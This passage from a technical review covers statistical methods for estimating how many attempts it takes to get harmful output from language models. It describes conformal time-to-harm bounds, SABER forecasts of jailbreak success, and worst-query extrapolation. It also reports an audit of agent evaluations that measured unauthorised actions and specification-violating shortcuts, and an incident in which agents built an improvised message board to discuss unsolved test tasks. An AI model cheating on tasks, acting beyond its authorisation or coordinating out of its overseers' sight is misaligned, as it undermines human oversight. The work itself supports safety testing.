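Davidov and colleagues first simulated 100,000 prompts, each a list of ten numbers with a known harm probability. They made 90% of the prompts likely to produce harm and the rest unlikely to. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could calculate the coverage of each method exactly. They repeated the calibration 20 times, with a target coverage of 90%.

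The uncalibrated quantile model missed the 90% coverage target. A naive calibration, which drew the cap for every prompt from the same geometric distribution, covered far too few prompts at small budgets and too many at large ones. Coverage under the optimised allocation stayed close to 90% at every budget and varied least between repetitions. Coverage was also close to 90% when each prompt had the same expected budget and run lengths had a maximum M, so much of the improvement seems to come from M rather than from the optimisation.

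The second experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, which contains the first halves of 99,442 sentences. Llama 3.2 1B completed the sentences, and the Detoxify classifier labeled the completions as toxic or non-toxic. Half the prompts went into training and a fifth into calibration.

This time the uncalibrated bounds were too low, so they held more often than required. The naive method again failed at small budgets. The optimised method came close to 90% at every budget tested, and its bounds rose with the budget until they exceeded the uncalibrated ones. To check a bound, Davidov and colleagues sampled the test prompt up to the number of times given by the bound, with a maximum of 2,400. The optimised bounds were all below 2,400, so the researchers could measure their coverage directly. For the other two methods, they could only give a range for the coverage.

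The experiment used about 30 million responses, of which about 25 million (500 for each of 49,721 training prompts) went into fitting the quantile model. The budget B covers only calibration, so the optimisation applied to the smaller share of the responses. Davidov and colleagues say they are now studying how to allocate the training budget.

### Prompts that the 90% does not describe

Coverage of 90% is an average over all prompts. If a fifth of the prompts are hostile, a bound that holds for every mild prompt but only half of the hostile ones still has 90% coverage. Davidov and colleagues warn against picking out the prompts with the highest or lowest bounds and assuming that 90% still applies to them. A developer might want to do this to skip further checks on prompts with high bounds, but those are also the prompts whose bounds are most likely to be too high.

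Davidov and colleagues hope to extend the guarantee to such groups by drawing on *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025). The method in that paper supports screening decisions by testing whether an individual will survive past a chosen threshold, rather than predicting a survival time. A red team could similarly test which prompts will get through 1,000 attempts without a harmful output.

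The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Ordinary users' requests change over time, and attackers look for requests that the testers didn't think of. Calibrating on sentence completions therefore gives no guarantee for jailbreaks.

The bound also applies to the first output the judge flags, which may not be harmful. Davidov and colleagues treated Detoxify's labels as correct because people could not label millions of outputs. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 1,000, the 90% lower bound would be limited to about 106 attempts, even for a prompt that never produces harm.

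### Caps that respond to the outputs

The guarantee requires the cap to be independent of the time to harm, given the prompt. A tester breaks this condition by reading the first few outputs and then deciding how long to continue. Stopping at the first harmful output doesn't break it, because the cap was already fixed.

Suppose the quantile model can't distinguish between two equally common kinds of prompt. Harm comes before the predicted bound on 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second, so the true share is 10%. The model's first response shows which kind a prompt is. Testers continue every run that looks promising, but only a tenth of those that look hopeless. Overall, 55% of runs continue, and giving them all a weight of 1/0.55 leads to

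(0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 0.1 × 2%) / 0.55 = 16.5%.

The bound is then lower than necessary. If the testers instead continued every hopeless run and a tenth of the promising ones, the estimate would be 3.5% and the bound would be dangerously high.

Separate weights correct this, as they did for early stopping, provided that testers choose at random which runs to continue and record the probabilities. In the first case, the hopeless runs that continue get a weight of 10, and the estimate becomes 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 0.1 × 2% × 10, which is 10%. The weights can become extreme if testers decide several times in a run whether to continue. A 90% chance of continuing after each of 50 attempts gives a weight of 194, while a 50% chance at each of three checkpoints gives a weight of 8. The coverage theorem assumes that caps are drawn from the prompts alone, and an unbiased estimate isn't enough to extend it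 to decisions made during a run.

*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) introduces DAPRO, a method for dynamic allocation in conversations. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) adapts DAPRO's evaluation procedure to tasks that arrive one after another. The adapted method, PROBE, uses the results of earlier tasks to set the bound and the sampling probability for the next one. It calculates an upper bound on the time an agent needs to succeed, rather than a lower bound on the time to harm.

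When a task takes longer than its bound, PROBE makes later bounds longer, and when a task finishes in time it makes them shorter. The difficulty is that it observes only some tasks. With probability π it runs a task up to its bound, and otherwise it doesn't run the task at all. It fills the gaps with a model's guess ρ of the chance that the bound fails, and the feedback from each task is

- ρ if PROBE didn't run the task;
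- ρ × (1 − 1/π) if it did and the task finished in time;
- 1/π + ρ × (1 − 1/π) if it did and the task took longer.

With a guess of 10% and a π of 25%, these values are 0.1, −0.3 and 3.7. If the bound fails 20% of the time, the average feedback is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × (0.8 × −0.3 + 0.2 × 3.7), which is 0.2. The feedback is therefore correct on average even though the guess was half the true rate, but a better guess reduces the noise.

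Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software repairs, medical document searches and instruction-following tasks, with a target coverage of 90%. PROBE came close to the target, while a simpler weighted method gave longer bounds and covered more tasks than necessary. PROBE's guarantee doesn't require all tasks to come from one distribution, so it suits changing users better than a fixed calibration set. But the guarantee applies to the average over the stream of tasks, and it subtracts a margin for chance. With 1,000 tasks, a minimum π of 10% and 95% confidence, one part of that margin alone is about 25 percentage points.

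Lotan and colleagues suggest that similar bounds could show how many iterations pass before an agent behaves unsafely, although their experiments measured only success. To collect the data, they propose that an organisation continue some of the runs its employees stop early, using a sandbox so that the runs don't affect real work.

### When another ending comes first

Davidov and colleagues define a single event, so their method doesn't directly address cases where the model closes the conversation. It can be extended by treating the time to harm as infinite whenever another ending comes first, a convention Lotan and colleagues use for events that never happen. This extension is derived from the published method but is not itself a published result.

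The calibration estimate uses only runs whose assigned cap is at least as long as the predicted quantile q. For each of those runs, the log has to show whether harm came before q:

| How the run ended | Time to harm | Did harm come before q? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at attempt t | t | Yes, if t is less than q |
| Terminating refusal, filter block or another type of harm | Infinite | No |
| No ending by the cap | Greater than the cap | No, because the cap is at least q |

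Every answer is observable, so the estimate can be calculated as before. It remains unbiased because the random cap is independent of the time to harm, even when that time is infinite. The coverage argument relies on no other property of T. The exception is a run that a tester abandons before q, because nobody knows whether harm would have followed. The team has to finish that run or account for the abandonment in the weights.

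Testers need to log the assigned cap even when the model ends the conversation before reaching it. They also need to log how the conversation ended, or software may treat an early refusal as an early harmful output.

The resulting bound describes the cumulative incidence, not the net risk. In the invented log of 1,000 conversations, the hazards per turn were 0.2% for harm A, 0.4% for harm B and 10% for a refusal. A 98% lower bound for harm A depends heavily on how the analyst treats the other endings:

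| Treatment of refusals and harm B | 98% lower bound for harm A |
|---|---|
| Time to harm A is infinite | No limit |
| Nothing else could end the conversation, and the hazard stayed the same | Turn 11 |
| Counted as harm A by mistake | Turn 1 |

The first case has no limit because only 1.9% of conversations ever produce harm A, however long they run. In practice the method would report its maximum, M. The model closes most conversations before harm A occurs, but a reader could easily take M to mean that the model resists harm A at every turn. The second bound would suit a developer who plans to remove the closing feature, but it also requires continuing a random sample of refused conversations, because random caps don't make the refusals random.

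If a team wants bounds on two types of harm that both hold for 90% of prompts, it can calibrate each at 95%. Each bound then fails for at most 5% of prompts, so at least one fails for at most 10%, whether or not the harms are related.

*Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (2026) offers a more general approach. It calibrates predictions about whole histories, which can end in a final state such as death. A red-team run with several possible endings is a simple example of such a history. The method weights each case by the inverse of the probability of observing it until the prediction is settled, which may happen before the final state. If a refusal at attempt 7 settles whether harm came before q, a run capped at 20 attempts is usable even when q is 100. This would make no difference with the caps of Davidov and colleagues, which are either zero or long enough, but it could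 make more runs usable in a log with many intermediate caps.

Competing events are a bigger problem for upper bounds than for lower bounds. A 90% upper bound on the time to harm is a number of attempts within which 90% of runs produce harm, and no such number exists if more than 10% of runs end in some other way. For harm A, even a 2% upper bound would be infinite.

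## Predicting risk beyond the sampled budget

A calibrated lower bound cannot exceed the longest run the testers allowed. Attackers have no such limit, so a red team that sampled each prompt 100 times may still need to estimate how many prompts would produce harm within 1,000 attempts. It may also need to predict how the worst of 100,000 prompts would behave after testing only 1,000. Both forecasts depend on an assumption about unobserved behavior, and very different assumptions can fit the same log.

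### Two ways to misjudge the spread

Suppose 10% of prompts have a 1 in 100 chance of harm per attempt and the rest can never produce harm. The average rate is 1 in 1,000. If every prompt had that rate, 63% of them would produce harm within 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999^1,000). The true share is about 10%, because nearly all of the risky prompts produce harm by then but no others can.

When prompts differ in risk, a single average rate always overestimates the share that produce harm within N attempts. For a prompt with probability p of harm per attempt, the chance of harm within N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises quickly at small values of p and levels off near 100%. Extra risk on a prompt that would have produced harm anyway adds almost nothing, so the same total risk produces harm on fewer prompts when it is concentrated in a few of them.

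The average risk is enough when each attempt uses a new prompt drawn at random. Feng and colleagues show that the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 such attempts is 63%, however the risk is spread across prompts. A developer can therefore use the average to estimate incidents among many users, but not to estimate the risk from an attacker who keeps returning to one request.

The opposite error comes from giving each prompt its own observed rate. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing harm per attempt, and testers sample each one 100 times. About 905 prompts produce no harm and receive a rate of zero. The other 95 receive a rate of at least 1 in 100, which implies that nearly all of them will produce harm within 1,000 attempts. The forecast is therefore that about 9.5% of the prompts will produce harm within 1,000 attempts, when the true figure is 63%.

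Both sets of prompts yield about 100 harms in 100,000 attempts, but the harms come from about 63 prompts in the uneven set and about 95 in the even one. Testers can use this clustering to tell the sets apart, but they can see it directly only if they keep sampling each prompt after its first harm. If they stop there, they can look for less direct evidence by checking whether the pooled hazard falls.

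### Weak units fail first

Statisticians call an unrecorded difference in risk between units *frailty*, because the frailest patients tend to die first. Engineers find that the weakest new components also tend to fail first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new circuit boards have a weak solder joint. A weak board has a 2% chance of failing in each hour of use, and a sound one 0.01%. The hazard for the whole batch falls from 0.11% in the first hour to 0.012% after 200 hours, because nearly all the weak boards have failed by then. The hazard in the earlier pool of prompts fell for the same reason.

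Manufacturers exploit this with *burn-in*: they run new products before shipping them so that the weak ones fail in the factory. Customers then receive products with the lower hazard. Red-teaming a set of prompts doesn't have this benefit. The risky prompts drop out of the test, but the next attacker can still use them, so the low hazard at the end of a test doesn't describe the risk to a deployed model.

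Because the hazard keeps falling, extending the curve at the average hazard of the first 100 attempts will overstate the risk at 1,000. Holding the hazard at its value on attempt 100 will also overstate the risk, though by less. An accurate forecast therefore requires an estimate of how fast the hazard falls after attempt 100.

### Fitting the spread with SABER

In their method, SABER, Feng and colleagues assume that the prompts' harm rates follow a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many prompts have rates close to zero.

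If a prompt has rate θ, the probability of k harms in n attempts is proportional to θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k). Nobody knows θ, so SABER averages this expression over the Beta distribution, which gives

B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, a standard integral that most statistical software can calculate. SABER multiplies these terms over all the prompts and picks the α and β that make the product largest. This is the *beta-binomial* likelihood. A prompt with no harms contributes the average probability of staying clean for n attempts, so the method never has to assign it a rate of zero.

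The same averaging works for a log that stops at the first harm. A run with its first harm at attempt t contributes B(1 + α, t − 1 + β)/B(α, β), and a run that reaches its cap c without harm contributes B(α, c + β)/B(α, β). The pooled hazard at attempt t is then

h(t) = α / (α + β + t − 1).

With α at 0.4 and β at 4, this is 9% at the first attempt, 0.39% at the hundredth and 0.04% at the thousandth, even though each prompt's own rate stays constant.

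The attack success rate at N attempts, ASR@N, is exactly 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β). For large N this is close to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − c × N^(−α),

where c is a constant that depends on α and β. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies the share of clean prompts by 10^(−α). A larger α makes that share fall faster. Feng and colleagues describe small α as the fast case in one passage, but their formula implies the opposite.

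Testers who gave every prompt n attempts already know ASR@n, so they can start the curve there and avoid estimating c. This is the *anchored* estimator:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose half the prompts produced harm within 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.4. The clean share at 1,000 attempts is 50% × 0.1^0.4, or about 20%, so the forecast is 80%. The same starting point gives very different results under the two mistaken assumptions:

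| Assumption about the prompts | By 100 attempts | By 1,000 | By 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no harm so far have a rate of zero | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rates follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 | 50% | 80% | 92% |
| All prompts have the same rate | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |

### How well SABER predicts

Feng and colleagues sampled 159 harmful requests 10,000 times each, for every combination of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They drew 100 of these attempts per request to predict ASR@1000. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a baseline that used each request's observed success rate.

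In one case against Llama 3.1 8B, the true rate was 88.0%. SABER predicted 88.9% and the baseline predicted 65.4%. SABER's largest error was against GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. SABER underestimated the rate more often than it overestimated it, and underestimating is the less safe error.

These are good results for a tenfold extrapolation, but the true ASR@1000 was above 70% in all twelve cases, so they don't show how SABER performs on a model that produces harm on only a few prompts, which would leave very little data for estimating α. The "true" rates also include the judges' false flags, which SABER forecasts along with the real harms.

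When Feng and colleagues gave each request a random number of attempts, from 1 to twice the average, forecast errors were consistently larger than with equal budgets. The likelihood can still use every request with its own n, but there is no longer a common ASR@n to serve as the anchor. Calculating c from the fitted α and β worked better in some of these cases. With an average of 50 attempts per request, it reduced the error by 0.8 points compared with anchoring at a target of 200, but was slightly worse at larger targets. The budgets in this test were unrelated to risk. If testers instead give extra attempts to prompts that look promising for reasons they didn't record, the fitted distribution may be wrong as well.

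With about 8,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got similar average errors from sampling 40 requests 200 times each (2.27 points) and 159 requests 50 times each (2.15 points). Davidov and colleagues' bounds need some long runs because they assume nothing about how the rates are distributed. SABER doesn't, because it assumes the rates follow a Beta distribution.

SABER can also be run backwards, to estimate how many attempts would break a given share τ of the prompts:

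N = n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α).

In the example, reaching 95% would take about 32,000 attempts. If α were 0.35 instead of 0.4, it would take 72,000, and if α were 0.45, it would take 17,000. Feng and colleagues tested this formula on three cases, using 200 attempts per request, and predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts when the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. All three targets were close to the 200 attempts already made, so the test provides little evidence about long extrapolations.

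The confidence interval for the anchored forecast covers only the uncertainty in α. It treats ASR@n as exact, although a 50% rate measured on 159 prompts has a margin of error of about 8 points if those prompts represent a larger population. It also assumes a Beta distribution, which Feng and colleagues' goodness-of-fit check supported in 9 of the 12 cases. In the other three, too many requests had observed rates near 0 or 1.

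### When to extrapolate at all

If the target N is no larger than the number of attempts made, no model is necessary. For a prompt with k harms in n attempts, the chance that N of those attempts, chosen at random, include at least one harm is

1 − C(n − k, N) / C(n, N),

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from n. A prompt with 2 harms in 100 attempts has a 19.1% chance of harm within 10.

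Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, compared this direct method with a model that mixes up to four Beta distributions. They used 104 sets of results from mathematics and science benchmarks, with 80 attempts per task, and measured correct answers instead of harms. One of their measures averages the success rate over every number of attempts from 1 to k. Multiplying this average by k is the same calculation as Talokar and colleagues' RMJD.

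With 10 attempts per task and a horizon of 60, using each task's observed rate gave an average error of 5.1 points in this measure, and the mixture reduced it to 2.9. Within the attempts already made, the direct method was more accurate in every comparison. Tironi and colleagues therefore recommend the direct method up to the budget and the mixture beyond it. They also show that such forecasts are uncertain when data are scarce. With 30 tasks and five attempts each, the 95% intervals at a horizon of 60 were 25 to 30 points wide.

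### Prompts that may never produce harm

A Beta distribution implies that every prompt will eventually produce harm, since it gives no prompt a rate of exactly zero. That may be wrong. A filter might block a certain request every time, for example. Medical researchers use *cure models* for diseases in which some patients never relapse. These models divide the population into a share π that will never have the event and a remainder that eventually will. Feng and colleagues describe a version for prompts:

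ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − c × N^(−α)).

As N grows, this levels off at 1 − π instead of 100%.

A finite budget can't show whether a prompt never produces harm or does so very rarely. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 100 harmful requests 100 times each on one defended model. They got no harmful output from 78, but more attempts might have produced harm from some of those requests. In one of Feng and colleagues' cases, the fitted distribution (α = 0.15, β = 0.50) puts 21% of prompts below a rate of 1 in 10,000. Replacing all those rates with zero lowers the predicted ASR@1000 by only about 0.3 points, or less than half a prompt out of 159. At a million attempts, however, it lowers the predicted ASR from 90% to 79%. No realistic amount of data at 1,000 attempts per prompt would settle which distribution is right.

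The estimate of π therefore depends on the shape the analyst assumes for the small rates. Without such an assumption, the analyst can conclude from the log only that the eventual share is at least the share of prompts that have already produced harm.

Some prompts that look safe do produce harmful outputs, but very rarely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. The most probable response was harmful for 1.6% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.3% with Olmo 3 7B. After 10,000 samples per request, the shares with at least one harmful response were 74% and 18%. Judge errors could account for part of this increase, because a judge that wrongly flags one output in 10,000 would flag 63% of safe requests at least once. The 18% for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of Olmo's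 responses, but its error rate may be higher for other models.

The same paper uses *importance sampling* to reduce the number of samples needed. The method changes the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then samples from the altered model. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so the average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harmful answers. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

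That makes rarer harms detectable, but a sufficiently low rate would still look the same as zero. The method also requires access to the model's internals. A result for one wording may not hold for another, since ordinary rewording of a request changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting the worst query

SABER predicts what happens when attackers repeat the same requests more often, while Jones and colleagues predict what happens when users send more queries. For example, a developer who has tested 1,000 queries could use their method to estimate how risky the riskiest of 100,000 will be.

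Their method starts from each query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a response shows the harmful behaviour. It then takes these steps:

1. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a higher score.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries.

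The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the largest values follow a pattern called the *Gumbel* type, in which the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises. Plotting that share on a logarithmic scale turns the exponential fall into a straight line.

Suppose the line predicts that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000. This tenfold increase in queries reduces the exponent of ten from 6 to 4, dividing it by 1.5. On this scale, each further tenfold increase divides the exponent by 1.5 again.

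| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Evaluation |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Evaluation |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A test with one response per query would almost certainly have found no harmful outputs, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce a harmful output about once in 60 attempts.

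Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that sought dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

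On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that fell within a factor of ten, the rest missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through ten points depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the evaluation set.

Most of the experiments also used a proxy for harm, the probability that the model would write one particular sentence. This is easy to calculate from token probabilities, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were still accurate, but each query needed at least 100 responses. Sampling also leaves many queries with an estimated probability of zero, for which the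 score is undefined, so testers need enough responses to find at least ten queries with estimates above zero.

### Later tests of the tail

Later evidence is mixed. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. It was about 60 times too low in one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error.

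They trace the errors to three causes. The highest evaluation scores depend partly on chance, which usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. If the true tail curves away from a straight line, the forecast may be too high or too low, depending on which way it curves. Finally, the evaluation set may contain no examples of a rare and dangerous kind of query, which makes the forecast too low.

In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's artificial tests, a particularly effective kind of attack made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random evaluation set of 44 prompts would miss it 87% of the time, but a deployment of 891 prompts would include it 94% of the time. If common prompts reveal little about how the model handles the rare kind, no forecaster can predict the deployment result from common prompts alone, even with a better curve.

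Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. The method may be useful, but a model trained to make one measurement predictable needs to be checked with other measurements, as Schwarzer and Niekum recommend.

Estimating the tail's shape rather than assuming it takes far more data than most red teams collect. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how heavy the tail of a small model's toxicity scores was, with and without noise added to the model's inputs. With 2,000 prompts, the noise appeared to make the tail much heavier, and a goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank by a factor of 30 and was negligible.

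Zhou also found that scores limited to between 0 and 1 can make a tail look heavy when it isn't. After a transformation removed the limits, the tails for four models were close to the Gumbel type or slightly lighter. This somewhat supports the straight line, although Zhou measured the toxicity of single responses, not elicitation probabilities.

A developer with records of real use could instead simulate deployment on prompts similar to the recorded ones and count the harmful outputs. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulation of this kind loses resolution when events are rare enough. Estimating the risk of the rarest harms still requires extrapolation or a method such as importance sampling.

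### When conversations end early

All these forecasts assume that every attempt takes place. When an attempt is a turn in a conversation that the model can close, later turns may never happen, so the forecast can overstate the risk per conversation. In the invented log of 1,000 conversations, extending harm A's hazard of 0.2% per turn to 1,000 turns gives a risk of 86%, but the cumulative incidence of harm A never exceeds 1.9%.

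Every conversation in the log has the same hazard of harm A for as long as it stays open. But a cure model fitted to the cumulative incidence of harm A would classify about 98% of conversations as incapable of producing it, because it would treat closed conversations like cured patients. If the developer removed the closing feature, those conversations would no longer appear immune.

The remedy for SABER is to treat a whole conversation as one attempt. Jiang and colleagues do something similar with mathematics problems. They use competing risks to estimate the probability that a single response finishes correctly within its token limit, then use a beta-binomial model to predict success over up to ten responses. The beta-binomial model brought the predictions closer to the observed rates. A red team could likewise calculate the cumulative incidence of harm within one conversation, then model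 how it varies between prompts.

This still assumes that the attacker can always open another conversation. Suppose the provider suspends the account with a probability of 1% after each harmless attempt, and the attacker can't return. An attacker who never succeeded would get 100 attempts on average. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful output, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of success. With suspensions, the chance is about 50%, because many attackers lose their accounts early and the few who get several hundred attempts gain little from the extra ones. A forecast for 1,000 attempts would apply to very few attackers, since only about one unsuccessful attacker in 23,000 would get that far.

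Early endings can also change which query is the worst. Suppose one query leads to harm in half of the conversations that reach turn 10, but the model closes 99% of its conversations before then. Another leads to harm in only 5% of conversations at turn 10, and the model never closes them early. The first query is ten times as dangerous among conversations that reach turn 10, but its risk per conversation is only 0.5%, compared with 5% for the second. Jones and colleagues' method can forecast the worst conversation if the scores come from probabilities per conversation, but the line needs refitting whenever an update changes how readily the model closes conversations.

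## Reporting an estimate and checking someone else's

Most mistakes in estimating a time to harm show up in the published totals, as long as the testers recorded enough about each run. A reader can often find these mistakes with simple arithmetic, without seeing any transcripts.

### What to record for each run

Here is a record for one invented conversation:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit of attempt | One turn of a conversation |
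| Ending and its index | Terminating refusal at turn 7 |
| Reason for stopping | The model closed the conversation; the last judge score was 2 out of 5 |
| Budget rule | Cap of 10 turns for every run, fixed in advance; the model did not know it |
| Generation limit | 1,024 tokens per turn; no turn reached it |
| Judge version | Name, release date and instructions; harmful means a score of 4 or 5 |
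| Distinct draws | Temperature 1.0, new random seed for each turn, no cached answers |
| Group | Request 31, second of four wordings, account 5 |

The judge's version matters because providers sometimes update a model without renaming it. If the judge becomes stricter halfway through a test, the hazard will seem to change even though the tested model hasn't.

Testers need to record whether each output was sampled separately, because a copy of an earlier output adds no information. At temperature 0, or if the provider caches answers, a model may return the same text every time, and 100 attempts on one prompt then count as a single draw. Identical outputs aren't always copies, though, since models often word short refusals the same way.

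A published estimate should come with at least the following:

- the quantity, the unit of attempt and the horizon;
- the number of runs and attempts, with a count for every type of ending;
- the number of runs still under observation at each attempt;
- the rules for setting caps and for stopping early, with any weights;
- the judge's error rates on similar outputs, and how many flags a person confirmed;
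- an interval that allows for related prompts;
- any assumption that the log can't test, and how far the estimate moves without it.

The counts of endings are the most useful item for the least effort, because with equal caps they give the cumulative incidences directly.

### A checklist

The checks run roughly from those that need only the published totals to those that need more detail about the method.

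| | Check | Error it detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the unit of attempt and the horizon. | Comparing a rate per response with a rate per conversation or strategy |
| 2 | Add up the endings. The total should equal the number of runs. | Dropping refusals, provider errors or cut-off outputs |
| 3 | See whether runs that the model closed count as censored. | Presenting the net risk as the share of conversations that produce harm |
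| 4 | Find out who set the caps, when, and what they knew. | Stopping that depends on the outcome |
| 5 | Compare the budgets behind any two rates. | Mistaking a longer search for a stronger attack or a weaker model |
| 6 | Compare the median with the share of runs that never produced harm. | Averaging only over the runs that did |
| 7 | If the hazard falls, ask whether the prompts differ in risk. | Mistaking differences between prompts for a change within runs |
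| 8 | Ask whether each explanatory factor was known at the attempt it is meant to explain. | Immortal-time bias |
| 9 | Estimate how many false flags the judge would produce in that many attempts. | Counting judge errors as harms |
| 10 | Find the share of outputs that reached the generation limit. | Missing harm that would have come later in the output |
| 11 | Count the independent prompts and distinct outputs. | Intervals that are too narrow |
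| 12 | Compare the horizon of the claim with the longest run. | Presenting a forecast as a measurement |

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-tested 11 jailbreak methods with equal numbers of calls to the target model and found another ranking that reverses as the number of calls grows. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a second model to search for better prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for random alterations of the text. Within 100 calls, the random alterations succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

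He and colleagues also report the average number of calls per request, counting each failure as 100. This is a restricted mean, so it depends on the 100-call cap. Random alterations averaged 64.2 calls against GPT-4o, but the 45.5% of requests that failed contribute 45.5 calls to that average. The successful requests took about 34 calls each.

A reported median can be checked in seconds against the share of runs that had no event. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), agents had 20 chances to take a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one. The paper reports a median time to the event of 17 steps, although 82.4% of the agents never took the small reward. That can't be a Kaplan-Meier median for all the runs, because the survival curve never falls to 50%.

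### An audit of 102 agent evaluations

Few published evaluations of agents contain enough information for all these checks. For the audit, Bouke searched for work dated from January 2025 to 26 September 2026 and stopped after two consecutive rounds of queries found nothing new. An evaluation qualified if an agent acted over several steps and the testers measured at least one of five things: unauthorised action, stopping on an impossible task, shortcuts that violate the specification, budget exhaustion or persistence. Single-turn jailbreak tests didn't qualify, so the audit provides little direct evidence about repeated sampling of a fixed prompt.

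The same form recorded each evaluation's unit of attempt, budget, outcomes and released data. A script then applied fixed rules to these entries to determine which hazards can be estimated from the published material.

| Finding | Evaluations, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Recorded an out-of-scope effect or a specification violation | 87 |
| Treated safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Recorded both as outcomes in their own right | 20 |
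| Distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, at least partly | 23 |
| Merged budget exhaustion with failure | 79 |
| Did not state whether the agent knew its budget | 90 |
| Released step-by-step records, at least in part | 26 |
| Reported every field needed | 0 |

The evaluation that came closest tested whether more reasoning effort led to more unauthorised tool use. It released 840 runs, separated budget exhaustion from failure and recorded blocked attempts, but it had no category for safe stopping.

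To address these gaps, Bouke proposes that evaluators state their unit and budget, and whether the agent knew the budget. They should count safe stopping separately from failure, report the share of runs that exhausted the budget, and distinguish attempts that the environment blocked from those that took effect. They should also release step-by-step records, or at least counts of each type of event at each attempt.

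The full record has one row per attempt. Each row shows whether the agent tried to stop and whether the system let it stop. Runs that share a task are marked so that analysts can allow for the connection between them. For reports of real incidents, Bouke also asks whether the agent could have completed its task within its permitted scope. Nine of the 22 incident reports in the audit left this unclear.

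Missing counts limit what a reader can calculate, even from a detailed report. OpenAI described an incident in which agents built an improvised message board during a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there, however many tasks the agents discussed. But a reader can't calculate the hazard per attempt, because OpenAI didn't give the number of attempts.

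The audit has its own weaknesses. Bouke, the paper's only author, designed the model and wrote the questions from it. One auditor extracted the answers, and a second extractor, working blind, repeated the work on 30 of the evaluations. The two agreed only half the time on the unit of attempt, and 87% of the time on whether an evaluation coded safe stopping at all. A third pass over 50 evaluations changed 108 of the first auditor's 550 answers, about a fifth. The other 52 evaluations were read only once.

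The figure of 79 also includes evaluations that never mentioned the difference between budget exhaustion and failure, because the form recorded silence as "no". Some of those testers may have distinguished the two without saying so. When Bouke counted every partial or undetermined answer in the evaluations' favour, the number that treated safe stopping as a separate outcome rose from 26 to 38, still well under half. The broad pattern is therefore fairly secure, though the exact counts are uncertain.

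The zero in the last row is less serious than it looks, because an evaluation that measures only how often agents cheat within 50 turns can give a valid answer without recording blocked attempts. Such an evaluation fails Bouke's test, which requires data for every hazard in the model.

### A median of 2 when 90% of prompts survive

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, sent 60 harmful prompts word for word to three small models. Each prompt went to each model up to ten times, in a fresh conversation every time, until a judge found a jailbreak.

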